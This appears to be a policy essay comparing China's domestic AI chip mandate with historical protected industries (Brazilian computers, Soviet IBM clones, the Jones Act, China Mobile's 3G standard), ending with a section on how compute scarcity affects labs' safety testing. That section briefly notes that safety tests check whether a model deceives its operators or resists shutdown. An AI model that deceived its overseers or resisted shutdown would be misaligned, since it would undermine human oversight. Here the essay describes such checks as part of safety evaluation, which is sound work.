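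By 2017 Chinese companies were building their own Fuxing trains, which carried passengers between Beijing and Shanghai at 350 kilometres an hour. China now has by far the longest high-speed network in the world. A line in Indonesia that opened in 2023 uses Chinese trains.

It is hard to measure how much of this the transfer rule caused, because with one ministry and one national programme there is no obvious group of similar Chinese train makers without foreign help to compare with. China also had some ability of its own before the transfer. An experimental Chinese train passed 320 kilometres an hour in 2002, although the ministry chose foreign designs over it. The transfer probably saved years of development, but that estimate is inferred from the order of events.

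The industry has also had state support throughout. China's state railway still buys Chinese trains, and a Chinese state bank lent most of the money for the Indonesian line. The trains are clearly good, but their makers have rarely had to win a high-speed order in open competition against the companies that taught them.

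## Protected industries that stayed behind

Protection can also keep an industry alive for decades without making it competitive, because firms with captive customers can keep selling products that trail the rest of the world. Their owners and workers then have good reason to resist any change. Brazilian microcomputers, the Soviet bloc's mainframes and American merchant ships are well-known examples. The Brazilian evidence is the most precise, because two economists used almost eight years of price lists to measure the gap with foreign computers. The evidence on Soviet computers and American ships consists mostly of dates, prices and output, which show how far those industries fell behind but are less useful for explaining why.

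### Brazil's reserved computer market

Brazil's military government began protecting the country's computer makers in 1977 because it wanted Brazil to develop its own technology. It kept foreign companies almost entirely out of the market for small computers, although the American companies IBM and Burroughs could still make mainframes in Brazil. Brazilian firms sold copies of American designs, including Apple machines and later IBM PCs. Ten firms accounted for about 80% of legal sales.

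Large companies and public agencies in Brazil had to buy domestic computers because inspectors could easily raid them. Individuals mostly bought smuggled computers, which made up 65% of the market by 1991, by some estimates. China's state-funded data centres are in much the same position as Brazil's large buyers, while its private labs have been able to buy chips on the grey market and rent them abroad.

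*Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995) compared Brazilian computers with American ones. Average prices are a poor guide to progress because computers gain memory and speed every year. Luzio and Greenstein therefore used the hedonic method, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price and then tracks the price of a machine with fixed features. Their data came from newspaper price lists and covered 513 Brazilian models from October 1984 to July 1992 (described in their earlier draft, Luzio and Greenstein, 1993).

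Brazilian firms improved quickly, but foreign firms improved faster. The draft's estimates imply that the inflation-adjusted price of a Brazilian machine with given features fell by about 22% a year between late 1984 and late 1989. In 1985, Brazilian buyers got about the same value for money as American buyers had in mid-1981. By 1990, the draft's estimate of the lag was a little over five years. The published article's estimate is three to five years.

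To catch up, a protected industry has to improve faster than the leaders for years, and Brazil's never did. Suppose it only matches their pace, with prices falling by 15% a year both at home and abroad, and it starts four years behind. A home-made machine then costs about 1.9 times as much as a foreign one. Four years later its price has nearly halved, but it still costs 1.9 times as much. Huawei likewise has to improve faster than Nvidia to catch up.

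Brazil's computer makers lagged partly because the law made them buy components from domestic suppliers. Parts such as transistors, capacitors and picture tubes cost two to five times the world price. Few companies made these parts, and none was competitive abroad. Licensing rules also made it hard for new firms to enter. A chip mandate could cause similar problems if it spread to memory and chipmaking equipment before the domestic versions were good enough.

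The published article estimates that access to foreign computers would have been worth nearly 20% of what Brazilian buyers spent on domestic microcomputers, down from 33% in the draft. Neither figure includes the harm to companies that needed good computers to make other things. By the end of the 1980s, Brazilian exporters, including carmakers that used computer-controlled machine tools, saw the policy as a costly obstacle. AI labs similarly need good chips to build their models.

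The policy ended with Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990 after promising to dismantle the protection by the end of 1992. Buyers held off, hoping to buy foreign machines, and Brazilian firms cut prices and dropped their least efficient products. The price of a machine with given features now fell by about 40% a year, and the lag behind the United States narrowed to about four years. Firms could apparently have cut prices earlier but did not until their customers could buy elsewhere. This is the best evidence in the study that protection itself held the industry back, but it is not conclusive, because Brazil's deep recession in 1990 would have pushed prices down anyway and the closure of weak firms also improved the average.

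Defenders of the programme tend to judge it by the skills it built. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits Brazilian officials with drawing local finance and industrial groups into computing, building domestic technical ability and limiting the influence of multinationals for more than a decade. A study of prices can't rule out a lasting gain in skills, because engineers may have taken theirs to other industries. But Luzio and Greenstein report in their draft that many engineers lost their jobs when protection ended, and that those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the engineers' later careers with those of similar people who never worked in the protected firms.

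Some of the skills may also be older than the policy. Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers* traces the origins of the industry partly to Brazil's scientists and engineers, while most accounts focus on the nationalist officials of the 1970s. The programme gave these scientists and engineers work, but it did not train those who had qualified before 1977.

### The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM

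In 1964 IBM introduced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same instructions, so customers could move to a bigger machine and keep their programs. In the Soviet Union, several institutes and factories each had their own designs, and their machines mostly could not run one another's software. The government wanted a family like IBM's, and its project to build one became known as Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series".

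The decision to copy IBM took several years. In January 1967, an official commission concluded that the new machines should copy a foreign design exactly so they could run foreign software. Officials then argued over British, German, French and American models and chose IBM's at the end of 1969, when the Soviet Union also signed a cooperation agreement with five East European countries. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked a plan to follow System/360 about five years earlier.

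The Soviet bloc copied IBM's computers to get their software. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, V. K. Levin, an engineer who led the pilot project, writes that nobody in the Soviet Union was then seriously trying to write a complete operating system, database software and the other basic programs that users needed. Copying IBM supplied them all at once. IBM's designs were also proven, so the bloc avoided the risk of putting its effort into a bad one.

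The copies varied in quality. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), an East German model, the ES-1040, loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran its programs without trouble. A Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020 failed. Users of the less faithful copies could therefore run less of the software that had been the reason for copying.

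The first Ryad machines went into production in 1972, seven or eight years after the first System/360 models. The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It forecast that the lag would grow to about 15 years, with the bloc using machines in the late 1980s comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s.

#### How compatibility tied the bloc to IBM

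A law kept Brazil's large buyers from leaving. Ryad's users had no real alternative either, because nearly all of the bloc's work on general-purpose computers went into these machines. They were also locked in, since each program a Soviet enterprise wrote for Ryad and each operator it trained made switching to a different design less attractive. The planners could not abandon IBM's architecture without making much of this software and training useless.

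Copying IBM made the bloc's progress depend on when IBM released new machines. Engineers could not copy a machine until IBM had shown what it did. They then had to gather the technical details, design circuits that Soviet or East European factories could make, and get the machine into production. By then, IBM had usually moved on to a newer one. The second generation of Ryad computers imitated IBM's System/370, which appeared around 1970, but its first prototypes were not ready until 1976.

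Huawei has avoided part of this problem by building its own software platform, CANN, instead of copying Nvidia's chips instruction by instruction. But its customers do not get the ready-made software that Ryad's designers hoped to have for free.

#### Copying, planning and export controls

Accounts of Soviet computing disagree about what caused the lag, and one view blames the decision to copy Western designs. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a narrative history, describes how the Soviet bloc gave up on outdoing the West after its BESM-6 computer approached but did not surpass the Western state of the art. Planners wanted proven designs that suited mass production, and hoped to have 35,000 Ryad machines running by 1980. A country that copies may keep up better for a while, but it gets less practice at designing new machines.

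Levin disagrees that the bloc gave up much. In his view, the Soviet Union had too little experience to design a good family of computers of its own, and the European companies it might have copied later fell further behind IBM. He had a personal stake in the decision, but his point about the missing software is hard to dismiss.

Copying also cannot easily explain a growing lag. A country that copies each generation of IBM machines at the same speed should stay about the same number of years behind. If the gap widens, its factories are probably having more trouble with each generation. This fits the CIA's findings of weaknesses in supply, administration, microelectronics, maintenance and software support. According to Levin, the directors of Soviet computer plants were also uneasy about a common design because each was already making its own machine. He recalls that few Soviet organizations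 in the 1960s could name a concrete problem for which they urgently needed a computer. Organizations with little need for computers are unlikely to press factories to improve them.

An American embargo kept IBM out of the Soviet market, and the Soviet government never provided enough foreign currency to license British or German designs. But Western export controls did not keep out IBM's designs. Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals, and the CIA judged that technical information, both public and proprietary, helped Ryad's developers more than getting hold of IBM hardware did.

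The bloc could not learn to make good components in the same way. Soviet and East German engineers had tried to build machines on IBM's design before 1969 and failed because their circuits were not good enough. The controls may have mattered more here, although the evidence does not show how much better Soviet components would have been without them. China's chipmakers face a similar split between design and manufacturing today.

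Differences within the Soviet bloc suggest that Western export controls only partly explain why its computers lagged. East Germany and the Soviet Union faced broadly the same restrictions, yet the CIA thought the East German ES-1040 had the best-balanced design of the first Ryad machines. It also rated the engineers at the Soviet plant in Kazan above those in Yerevan. Better management and engineering could therefore have narrowed the gap with the West despite the embargo.

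*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey published while the Ryad project was under way, called the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological, political and economic importance. They gave factories, ministries and research institutes their first common set of computers that could share programs.

### The Jones Act and American shipbuilding

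The Jones Act, part of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, requires ships that carry cargo between American ports to be built in the United States, and owned and crewed by Americans. It extended rules from the early 19th century. Shipyards may import engines and some hull sections, but they must assemble the ship in the United States.

The Congressional Research Service's *Shipping Under the Jones Act* (2019), from the research arm of the US Congress, gathers estimates of how much more American ships cost than foreign ones:

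| Period | Price of a US-built ship compared with a foreign one |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 1.2 times |
| 1930s | 1.5 times |
| 1950s | 2 times |
| 1990s | 3 times |
| 2019 | About 4 times for a tanker, perhaps 5 for a container ship |

The estimates come from different studies and cover different ships, so only the trend is reliable. Recent prices are in the same range. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the Act, reports an industry estimate of at least $240 million for an American medium-range tanker, compared with $51 million abroad. No American yard has delivered such a tanker since 2017. Three container ships for the shipping company Matson cost more than $335 million each, compared with at most $75 million overseas. *Matson Christens First Aloha Class Containership at Hanwha Philly Shipyard* (Schuler, 2026) covered the first of them in October.

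The United States built 0.03% of the world's commercial ship tonnage in 2025 and ranked 19th, according to United Nations data cited by Cato. China, South Korea and Japan together built 91%, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). In the 1970s, American yards built about 5% of the world total, or 15 to 25 ships a year. Their output fell to around five ships a year in the 1980s and was still around five in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Commercial Shipbuilding in a Global Context* (2023).

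#### Customers who stopped buying

The Jones Act stops American shipping companies from buying foreign ships for domestic routes, but it cannot make them buy new American ones, and many keep their old ships instead. Pasha Hawaii sent both of its container ships, built in 1980, to China for new engines. Another company plans to run its tankers until they are 40 years old, twice the normal service life. The number of large ships that qualify under the Act fell from 181 in 2000 to 93 in 2019, according to Econofact's *The Jones Act and the Cost of Shipping Between U.S. Ports* (2026).

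Mainland customers can also avoid ships by using trucks, railways and pipelines. East Coast buyers import fuel on foreign ships when that is cheaper than bringing it from Texas. Large Jones Act ships mostly serve Hawaii, Alaska and Puerto Rico, and carry fuel to Florida, where there are few alternatives.

Protected American shipyards get too few orders to build ships cheaply. The Philadelphia yard, one of the busiest, built 18 large cargo ships from 2010 to 2023. At the end of 2022 the United States had five large ocean-going ships on order, while China had 1,794. A yard that builds one or two ships a year gets little practice and has to spread its fixed costs over those few ships. The resulting high prices discourage further orders. Captive demand helps an industry learn only if customers place orders.

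American shipowners on international routes can buy their ships abroad, and they do. Since 1912, they have been able to register foreign-built ships in the United States for use on those routes. The government offers loan guarantees and tax deferrals to owners who buy American ships instead, but the Congressional Research Service found that none of the American-flagged ships in foreign trade was built in the United States.

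The Act is only one cause of the decline. The OECD (2026) reports that the number of active commercial yards in the United States has fallen by more than 70% since 1975, but the European Union's share of world output also fell, from over 20% in 2000 to 4–5%. Some observers mainly blame Washington's decision in the 1980s to end a subsidy that covered the difference between American and foreign prices. Chinese subsidies later took work from yards everywhere, but they can't explain why the United States built only 0.25% of world tonnage in 1999, when China built only 5%.

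Without the Act, American yards would probably build even fewer cargo ships. The Congressional Research Service thinks the domestic-building rule likely supports all of the country's commercial ship construction. If so, the Act has kept the industry alive without making it competitive, as its opponents predicted. In 1919 a minority of a House committee argued that American steelmakers had been "unable to compete until they had to", and expected the same of shipbuilders.

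#### Why the rule lasts

According to Econofact, the Jones Act keeps its political support because the companies and workers who benefit each gain a lot, while the cost is spread over millions of consumers who hardly notice it. The beneficiaries have also been good at closing loopholes. In 1891 a shipper sent 250 kegs of nails from New York to California by way of Belgium so it could use foreign ships for both legs, and a court ruled that this was legal. Congress banned the practice two years later. The Jones Act itself closed another loophole, which let shippers send Alaska's cargo through Canada. Its sponsor, Senator Wesley Jones, represented Washington State, whose port of Seattle stood to gain the business.

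The most recent dispute began in March 2026, when the Trump administration waived the Jones Act for oil and some other goods because the war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices. By November, foreign ships had carried about 90 million barrels of petroleum between American ports, according to The Maritime Executive's *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver Into 2027* (2026). Shipowners, shipbuilders and members of Congress objected, and in August the administration began checking whether an American ship was available before approving each voyage. It has since extended the waiver to 14 February 2027, making it the longest in the law's history (Schuler, *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days as U.S. Maritime Groups Sound*, 2026).

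The industry complains mainly that each extension leads investors to think the market for American ships could disappear at any time. The complaint is partly self-interested, but it also describes a real problem with temporary protection. A yard will not buy better equipment if it expects to lose its customers before the investment pays off. If the government promises to keep the protection, the yard has more reason to invest but less reason to do so quickly.

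#### The defence argument

Supporters say the Jones Act exists for war, when the country may need its own ships, sailors and yards. Goure (2017), in *Contribution of the Jones Act*, argues that without it the government would have to subsidize shipbuilding heavily, pay far more for naval vessels and rely on foreign ships to carry military cargo. The American Maritime Partnership, the industry's main lobby group, argues in *Staying Afloat* (2024) that the country needs the Act to compete with China's huge commercial fleet and shipyards.

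The Act's record in war is less impressive. The Cato Institute (2020) found that only 8 of the 281 reserve and chartered ships that the United States used in the 1990–91 Gulf War qualified under the Act. Econofact reports that only one of the five yards that build major vessels for the Navy and Coast Guard also builds commercial ships for the protected market. The military has cut back a plan to build its transport ships in the United States because of the cost, and intends to buy more used foreign ones.

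The argument is stronger for sailors and smaller yards. In 2018 the head of the US Maritime Administration told Congress that the Act's requirements provide jobs for most American merchant sailors, whom the military needs to crew its reserve ships. GAO's *Commercial Shipbuilding* (2025), from the congressional audit office, reports that domestic commercial customers provide much of the work for yards that don't build the Navy's main warships. These yards also repair government vessels. But the number of large ships has been falling, and with it the number of sailors who know how to run them.

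Congress could pay for sailors and repair yards directly and let shipping companies buy their ships anywhere. Goure expects that to be expensive, and Congress would have to approve the cost in the federal budget every year. The Act instead puts most of the cost into shipping bills in places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Its supporters can accept that American ships will never be cheap, because they mainly want the country to be able to build some. Beijing could defend its chip mandate in the same way, as a guarantee that China will always have some AI chips of its own, but that would not improve the country's best models.

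## What separated success from failure, and what the buyers paid

Explanations of why protected industries catch up tend to rely on five conditions: competition among the protected firms, pressure to export, an end date for protection that firms believe in, access to foreign tools and parts, and a foreign frontier slow enough to catch. Only the first has strong statistical support. The other four loosely fit the histories of French cotton, Korean heavy industry, Chinese batteries and trains, Brazilian computers, Soviet mainframes and American ships.

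### Which conditions matter

Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, tested the competition condition on all medium and large Chinese enterprises from 1998 to 2007. They measured competition with the Lerner index, a product's price minus the cost of making one more unit, divided by the price. A lower index means more competition. Subsidies, tax holidays, loans and tariffs raised productivity growth when officials directed them to competitive sectors, spread them over more firms, or favoured younger and more productive firms. The study did not cover orders to buy domestic products, so it applies to a chip mandate only by analogy. But the reasoning still applies, because a chipmaker whose customers must buy Chinese can still lose them to another Chinese chipmaker.

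China's mobile phone makers show how an industry can stall without exports. In 1999 the government began to license handset production, barred new foreign manufacturers and subsidized domestic research. Domestic brands went from nothing in 1998 to 55% of the Chinese market in 2003, but soon fell back below half (Marukawa 2014, *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars*). Foreign patent owners had tacitly agreed not to charge these companies licence fees as long as they sold only in China, which gave them a reason to stay at home. Nokia made tens or even a hundred times as many phones and could undercut them.

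The success of exporting firms is weak evidence that exporting caused it, though, because good firms find it easier to export. Protecting domestic firms can also close foreign markets to them. VoxChina's *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO* estimates that foreign tariffs in response to Chinese subsidies cancelled about 25% of the subsidies' effect on firms' revenue growth.

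The evidence that an end date helps is less straightforward. Protection ended or weakened in France, South Korea and the Chinese battery industry, but apparently nobody had announced the date in advance. In South Korea the change followed the assassination of President Park in 1979, which steelmakers could not have planned for. The best support comes from Brazil, where firms cut prices quickly once the government had said when it would let foreign computers in. The Jones Act has protected American shipyards for more than a century, and they have had little pressure to improve.

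Access to foreign tools and parts better distinguishes the successes from the failures. Korean firms imported many inputs almost duty-free and Chinese train makers began with foreign designs, while Brazil's computer makers had to buy expensive local components and Soviet engineers could not get good circuits. French cotton is an exception, since it succeeded even though Britain banned exports of spinning machines. American shipyards are another, because they could import engines and still fell behind.

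Slow progress at the technological frontier did not save American shipbuilding either. Chinese battery makers caught up even though batteries were improving fast, but they had entered early, when extra sales cut their costs the most.

Seven cases are too few to establish which conditions caused success. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and some conditions tend to occur together, since a government that lets firms import tools often wants them to export as well. The cases are also far from a random sample. Governments tend to back promising industries, and researchers study successes more often, partly because surviving firms leave more records. The people who chose the conditions also already knew how the cases had turned out. Even the careful studies of France, Korea and batteries do not show that protection would have the same effect on AI chips.

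### China Mobile and the home-grown 3G standard

Customers can lose even when a protected industry gains. China Mobile, the country's largest mobile operator, is the closest parallel to China's AI labs. It had to build its 3G network on a Chinese standard while its rivals used foreign ones.

A mobile standard fixes how phones and base stations exchange signals. Operators elsewhere had used two 3G standards, W-CDMA and CDMA2000, since about 2001. The Chinese standard, TD-SCDMA, grew out of work by two Chinese engineers who had founded a company in Texas. Datang, a state-owned company, then developed it with help from Siemens of Germany. Marukawa (2010), in *Chinese Innovations in Mobile Telecommunications*, calls the technology by no means inferior to its foreign rivals.

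The government protected TD-SCDMA by setting aside 155 megahertz of radio spectrum for its type of system, compared with 180 for the two foreign standards together. It also gave manufacturers 700 million yuan, which they paid to Datang as licence fees. And it refused to let any Chinese operator start a foreign-standard 3G service until TD-SCDMA was ready, so China got 3G about eight years after Japan.

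In January 2009 the government assigned the third-generation (3G) standards W-CDMA to China Unicom, CDMA2000 to China Telecom and TD-SCDMA, the Chinese standard, to China Mobile. China Mobile had wanted W-CDMA, which used the same core network technology as its existing second-generation (2G) system. Officials hoped that China Mobile's more than 500 million customers would make the Chinese standard succeed. They also let the company start a commercial trial in April 2008, a year before China Telecom launched its service and 18 months before China Unicom did.

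A consulting firm linked to the government forecast 34 million TD-SCDMA users in 2010. There were 8 million by that April, and some of those had only a fixed-style telephone that China Mobile gave away to customers who paid 120 yuan in advance for calls. By December the total was 20.7 million. The shares below come from Marukawa's subscriber figures for the three operators:

| End of year | China Mobile's 3G users | Share of all 3G users | Share of all 2G users |
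|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.4 million | 33% | 72% |
| 2010 | 20.7 million | 44% | 71% |
| 2011 | 51.2 million | 40% | 71% |
| 2012 | 87.9 million | 38% | 71% |
| 2013 | 191.6 million | 46% | 70% |

If China Mobile's share of 3G users had matched its share of 2G users at the end of 2012, it would have had about 78 million more 3G users. Its share of all mobile users fell from 72% in 2009 to 62% in 2013.

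A shortage of phones explains much of this, and it mattered more than the quality of the radio technology. In June 2010 China Unicom's customers could choose from 94 models, many made for other countries' W-CDMA networks, while China Mobile's could choose from 28. *TD-SCDMA, LTE-TDD, and China Mobile* (2021) also cites heavy state direction and poor coordination among suppliers as causes.

By the end of 2014 China Mobile had spent about 200 billion yuan (around $32 billion) on its 3G network, compatible phones and marketing, according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014). It had by then decided to phase the network out after five years, RCR Wireless News' *RIP* reported.

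#### Who gained

Chinese equipment makers did much better than their customer, China Mobile. They won 88% of a 2009 tender worth more than 8.6 billion yuan, including 34% for ZTE, 22% for Huawei and 16% for Datang, according to Shanghai Daily's *Domestic firms acquire 88% share of China Mobile 3G bid*. But this is not evidence that TD-SCDMA made Huawei strong, since Huawei was already selling equipment to operators around the world and had applied for more patents than any other company in 2008.

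The delay to 3G also helped small, often unlicensed phone makers in Shenzhen by giving them extra years to master 2G technology. They sold about 70 million phones in China in 2008. The three operators' 3G services had attracted no more than 20 million users by April 2010.

Cheaper foreign technology may have been another gain. A 2013 study by Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that foreign patent owners cut their fees to try to keep competing Chinese standards from catching on. TD-SCDMA did not free phone makers from those fees altogether, because the American chip company Qualcomm claimed to hold critical patents on it too, according to MacroPolo's *From Windfalls to Pitfalls* (2018).

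#### Recovery in 4G and 5G

China Mobile recovered quickly in 4G. It launched a service in December 2013 on TD-LTE, the successor to TD-SCDMA, and by mid-2016 had 428.5 million of China's roughly 576 million 4G users, or 74%, according to *4G Breaks Through That Great Chinese Wall* (Bell, 2016). The regulator helped by making China Unicom and China Telecom wait until February 2015 for licences for the other main version of 4G, which they preferred.

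Compatibility was just as important. TD-LTE and its rival were versions of essentially the same standard, and one phone could work on both, as well as on older networks. TD-LTE also had foreign users, with 23 operators in 18 countries by October 2013, so China Mobile no longer had to wait for phone makers to build products for one Chinese network. Foreign suppliers also won a larger share of the contracts, taking a third of a 20-billion-yuan 4G tender, compared with 12% in 2009 (Shanghai Daily's *Huawei and ZTE win big in bidding*).

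The state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported that Chinese companies and institutes had declared 39.9% of the world's 5G patent families by 2022, ahead of the United States at 34.6%, and that Huawei led all applicants with 14%. Companies declare their own patents, so these shares are a better measure of effort than of the inventions' value. Vialle, Song and Zhang (2012), in *Competing with dominant global standards in a catching-up context*, call TD-SCDMA's market results unsatisfactory but suggest that it gave Chinese firms a chance to learn how to innovate. That learning probably helped in 5G, though its effect is hard to separate from that of Huawei's own research and sales abroad.

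Part of China Mobile's 200 billion yuan can therefore count as an investment in the national industry. But its customers had a worse choice of phones as a result, and Huawei and ZTE received much of the benefit.

### American computer makers and memory prices

The United States imposed a similar cost on its own computer makers in 1986. American chipmakers had accused Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling below a fair price. Under an agreement with Japan, the US Commerce Department set each Japanese company a minimum price every quarter for two kinds of memory chip sold to the United States, including DRAM, a computer's main working memory. Japan's trade ministry also pressed its companies to produce less so that prices would rise outside the United States.

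Irwin reports in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that the American price of the 256K, a common DRAM chip, almost doubled within weeks of the first price floors. New floors then brought the price down, but it rose again from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes the second rise mainly to booming demand for computers, along with the Japanese production cuts, so the agreement caused only part of it.

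The economist Kenneth Flamm put the cost at more than $100 on a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. That looks high, because a computer with one megabyte of memory needed 32 of these chips, and a rise of $1.30 per chip would add about $42. However, prices may have peaked above Irwin's year-end figures.

Two American companies gained most. Memory chips provided as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years. But the American firms that had left the DRAM business did not return, and a consortium that would have restarted production collapsed in January 1990. Japanese producers earned about $1.2 billion on the newer one-megabit DRAM in 1988, and high prices helped Samsung and other South Korean firms enter the market.

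Irwin cites a rough estimate that the agreement earned American chipmakers $260 million and foreign ones $835 million, and cost American buyers $1.2 billion. The estimate also attributes about 2,300 jobs in the American chip industry to the agreement, or about $520,000 in higher costs to buyers for each job.

*The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that the price floors hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. The floors did not apply in Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign rivals. China's AI labs have the same problem as those rivals, since a rule that makes computing expensive in China does not raise costs for OpenAI or Anthropic.

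In early 1989 the heads of the American computer makers IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby group to oppose the price floors, and the 1991 agreement dropped them. Chinese labs would have a harder case, because Japanese firms were willing to sell to American buyers, whereas Washington restricts what Nvidia can supply.

### Scoring AI chips

China's AI chip industry meets one of the five conditions in part and hardly meets the others:

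| Condition | AI chips at the end of 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition among domestic suppliers | More than ten designers, sharing a few factories | Partly |
| Pressure to export | Few sales abroad, and unmet demand at home | Hardly |
| Believable end date | None announced | No |
| Foreign tools and parts | Restricted for the most advanced chips | Mostly not |
| Frontier slow enough to catch | Nvidia's chips are improving faster | No |

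Huawei competes with Cambricon, Moore Threads and other chip designers, and some big technology companies favour specialized processors over general-purpose ones like Nvidia's, according to *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026). AI labs are also moving further into designing their own chips (Li, 2026, *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*). China Mobile is again a customer, using Biren's chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, MLex reports.

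But competition puts less pressure on chip designers when each can sell all it makes. Most of these designers depend on the same manufacturer, SMIC, so a buyer who is unhappy with Huawei may have to wait for Cambricon's chips too. SemiAnalysis points out that if Huawei's own factories succeed, they could free capacity at SMIC for Huawei's competitors. Buyers would then benefit more from the competition.

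Exports would test Chinese chips against Nvidia's, because foreign customers can choose between them. But while factories are at full capacity, each chip Huawei exports is one a Chinese lab does not get, so exports help the chip industry but hurt the labs.

Beijing would also struggle to set a believable end date, because Washington decides how much Nvidia can sell. Occasional approvals of foreign chips give domestic firms some reason to worry about losing customers, but don't give them a date to plan around.

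Restricted access to chipmaking tools is the hardest problem. SMIC has used its newest process to make a phone processor for Huawei, but in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expects the same process to produce too few good chips if SMIC uses it for much larger AI processors. One flaw can ruin a chip, and large chips are more likely to contain one. If flaws fall at random, averaging one for every two square centimetres of silicon, about 61% of one-square-centimetre chips will have none, compared with 5% of six-square-centimetre chips. Designers can save some flawed chips by switching off the faulty parts.

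The frontier is moving away as well. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in performance per chip to reach about 17.5-fold on paper by 2027.

#### What this means for the chipmakers

A simple total of the scores would be misleading, because the conditions probably differ in importance and the evidence for most of them is thin. Still, China's chipmakers look more like Brazil's computer makers than like China's battery makers. They could improve quickly and sell everything they make, yet still be years behind at the end of the decade.

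China's chipmakers have advantages that Brazil's firms lacked, including a huge home market, demanding customers such as DeepSeek, and a government that can pay for factories. The industry will therefore likely survive and become good enough for much of China's AI work. Beijing can encourage competition by spreading its support and orders across several firms, in line with what Aghion and colleagues found. It can do much less about foreign tools or how fast Nvidia improves, and the mandate changes neither.

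#### What this means for the labs

Labs will probably bear most of the cost over the next few years, and they are less protected than China Mobile was. China's regulator could delay China Mobile's domestic rivals, but Beijing can't delay model releases by labs in California. China Mobile also had its old 2G network, which kept gaining users until 2012. The labs have their existing Nvidia chips, but these lose value much faster than a telephone network because newer chips soon make them uncompetitive for frontier training.

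China Mobile's bad period lasted about five years. A lab that releases a flagship model every six months would release ten in that time. Even if the chip industry eventually succeeds, the labs that used its weaker chips while it improved may no longer be near the frontier.

The 4G recovery suggests that compatibility could reduce the burden of using domestic hardware. Marukawa argues that standards matter less as switching becomes cheaper, as it did once one phone could work on several networks. The nearest equivalent for AI labs is software that runs on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. It would reduce the engineering work of using domestic hardware, but it would not make slow chips faster. TD-SCDMA's radio technology had no comparable speed problem.

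Easier switching would also weaken one of the mandate's aims. A lab that can move its code to Huawei's chips in a few days can move it back to Nvidia's just as quickly when Beijing and Washington allow it. The labs would benefit, but Chinese chipmakers would have to make better chips to keep their customers.

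## What the mandate does to safety practices

Weaker chips could affect the safety practices of a country's labs as well as the quality of their models. Labs with little compute might test their models less. Labs that cannot serve many users might instead publish their models for anyone to run. Other governments might lose the chance to monitor Chinese AI through the chips it runs on. The mandate could also change how much risk Chinese and American labs take to win, by changing the gap between them. Interviews, company policies and independent assessments provide some evidence on testing and publication, but none of it separates the effects of the mandate from those of American export controls. The claims about monitoring and risk-taking rest mostly on argument.

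### Testing on a small budget

Developers test whether a model is dangerous by having it attempt harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and by checking whether it deceives its operators or resists shutdown. A lab can sell a model without running these tests, so a chip shortage gives it a reason to cut them.

Several people at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 told Graylin that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would let them have more compute if it really cared about safety. They had an interest in saying so, because Chinese participants also wanted Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. By the same reasoning, Beijing's refusal of the H200 would also harm safety, but they directed the complaint at Washington.

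Another finding from Graylin and colleagues weakens the argument that scarce compute reduces safety testing. They report that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and give little attention to chemical or biological misuse and almost none to losing control of a model. A lab that runs only the tests its regulator requires will run the same tests whether it has 30, 40 or 50 units of compute. Scarcity can cut only voluntary testing, and these labs apparently did little of that.

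Basic tests also need fewer chips than the argument implies. If a lab gave a model 1,000 tasks, repeated each one 100 times and let every attempt run to a million tokens, the tests would use 100 billion tokens. At Cunningham's estimate of 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day for 16,000 Ascend chips, that is less than an hour of capacity. Testing is also inference, which domestic chips do comparatively well.

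Other safety work takes more computing and engineering time. To find out whether someone could strip out a model's safeguards, a lab has to retrain copies of the model. The lab also needs engineers who can design good tests, and the mandate already takes up engineers' time. A lab that converts its model to another number format for Ascend chips, as DeepSeek did for the 910C, should test the converted version too, because rounding can change the answers.

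American labs have far more compute, yet the outsiders who test their models are also under pressure. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks before a release. Many share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. The largest tests are becoming too expensive to build and run, which supports the idea that scarce compute harms safety. But companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluation group METR, blames this arrangement for the short deadlines and limited access, and more chips would not change it.

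### Published tests and policies

Chinese AI companies publish very few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It matched published results to 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests in private. The 857 models average about 95 per company, so they probably include many minor versions.

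A chip shortage is unlikely to explain the low figure. The nine companies include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which have much more compute than MiniMax or Moonshot. If a shortage were the main reason for publishing so little, the three large companies should have published far more often, but a total of only 31 makes that unlikely.

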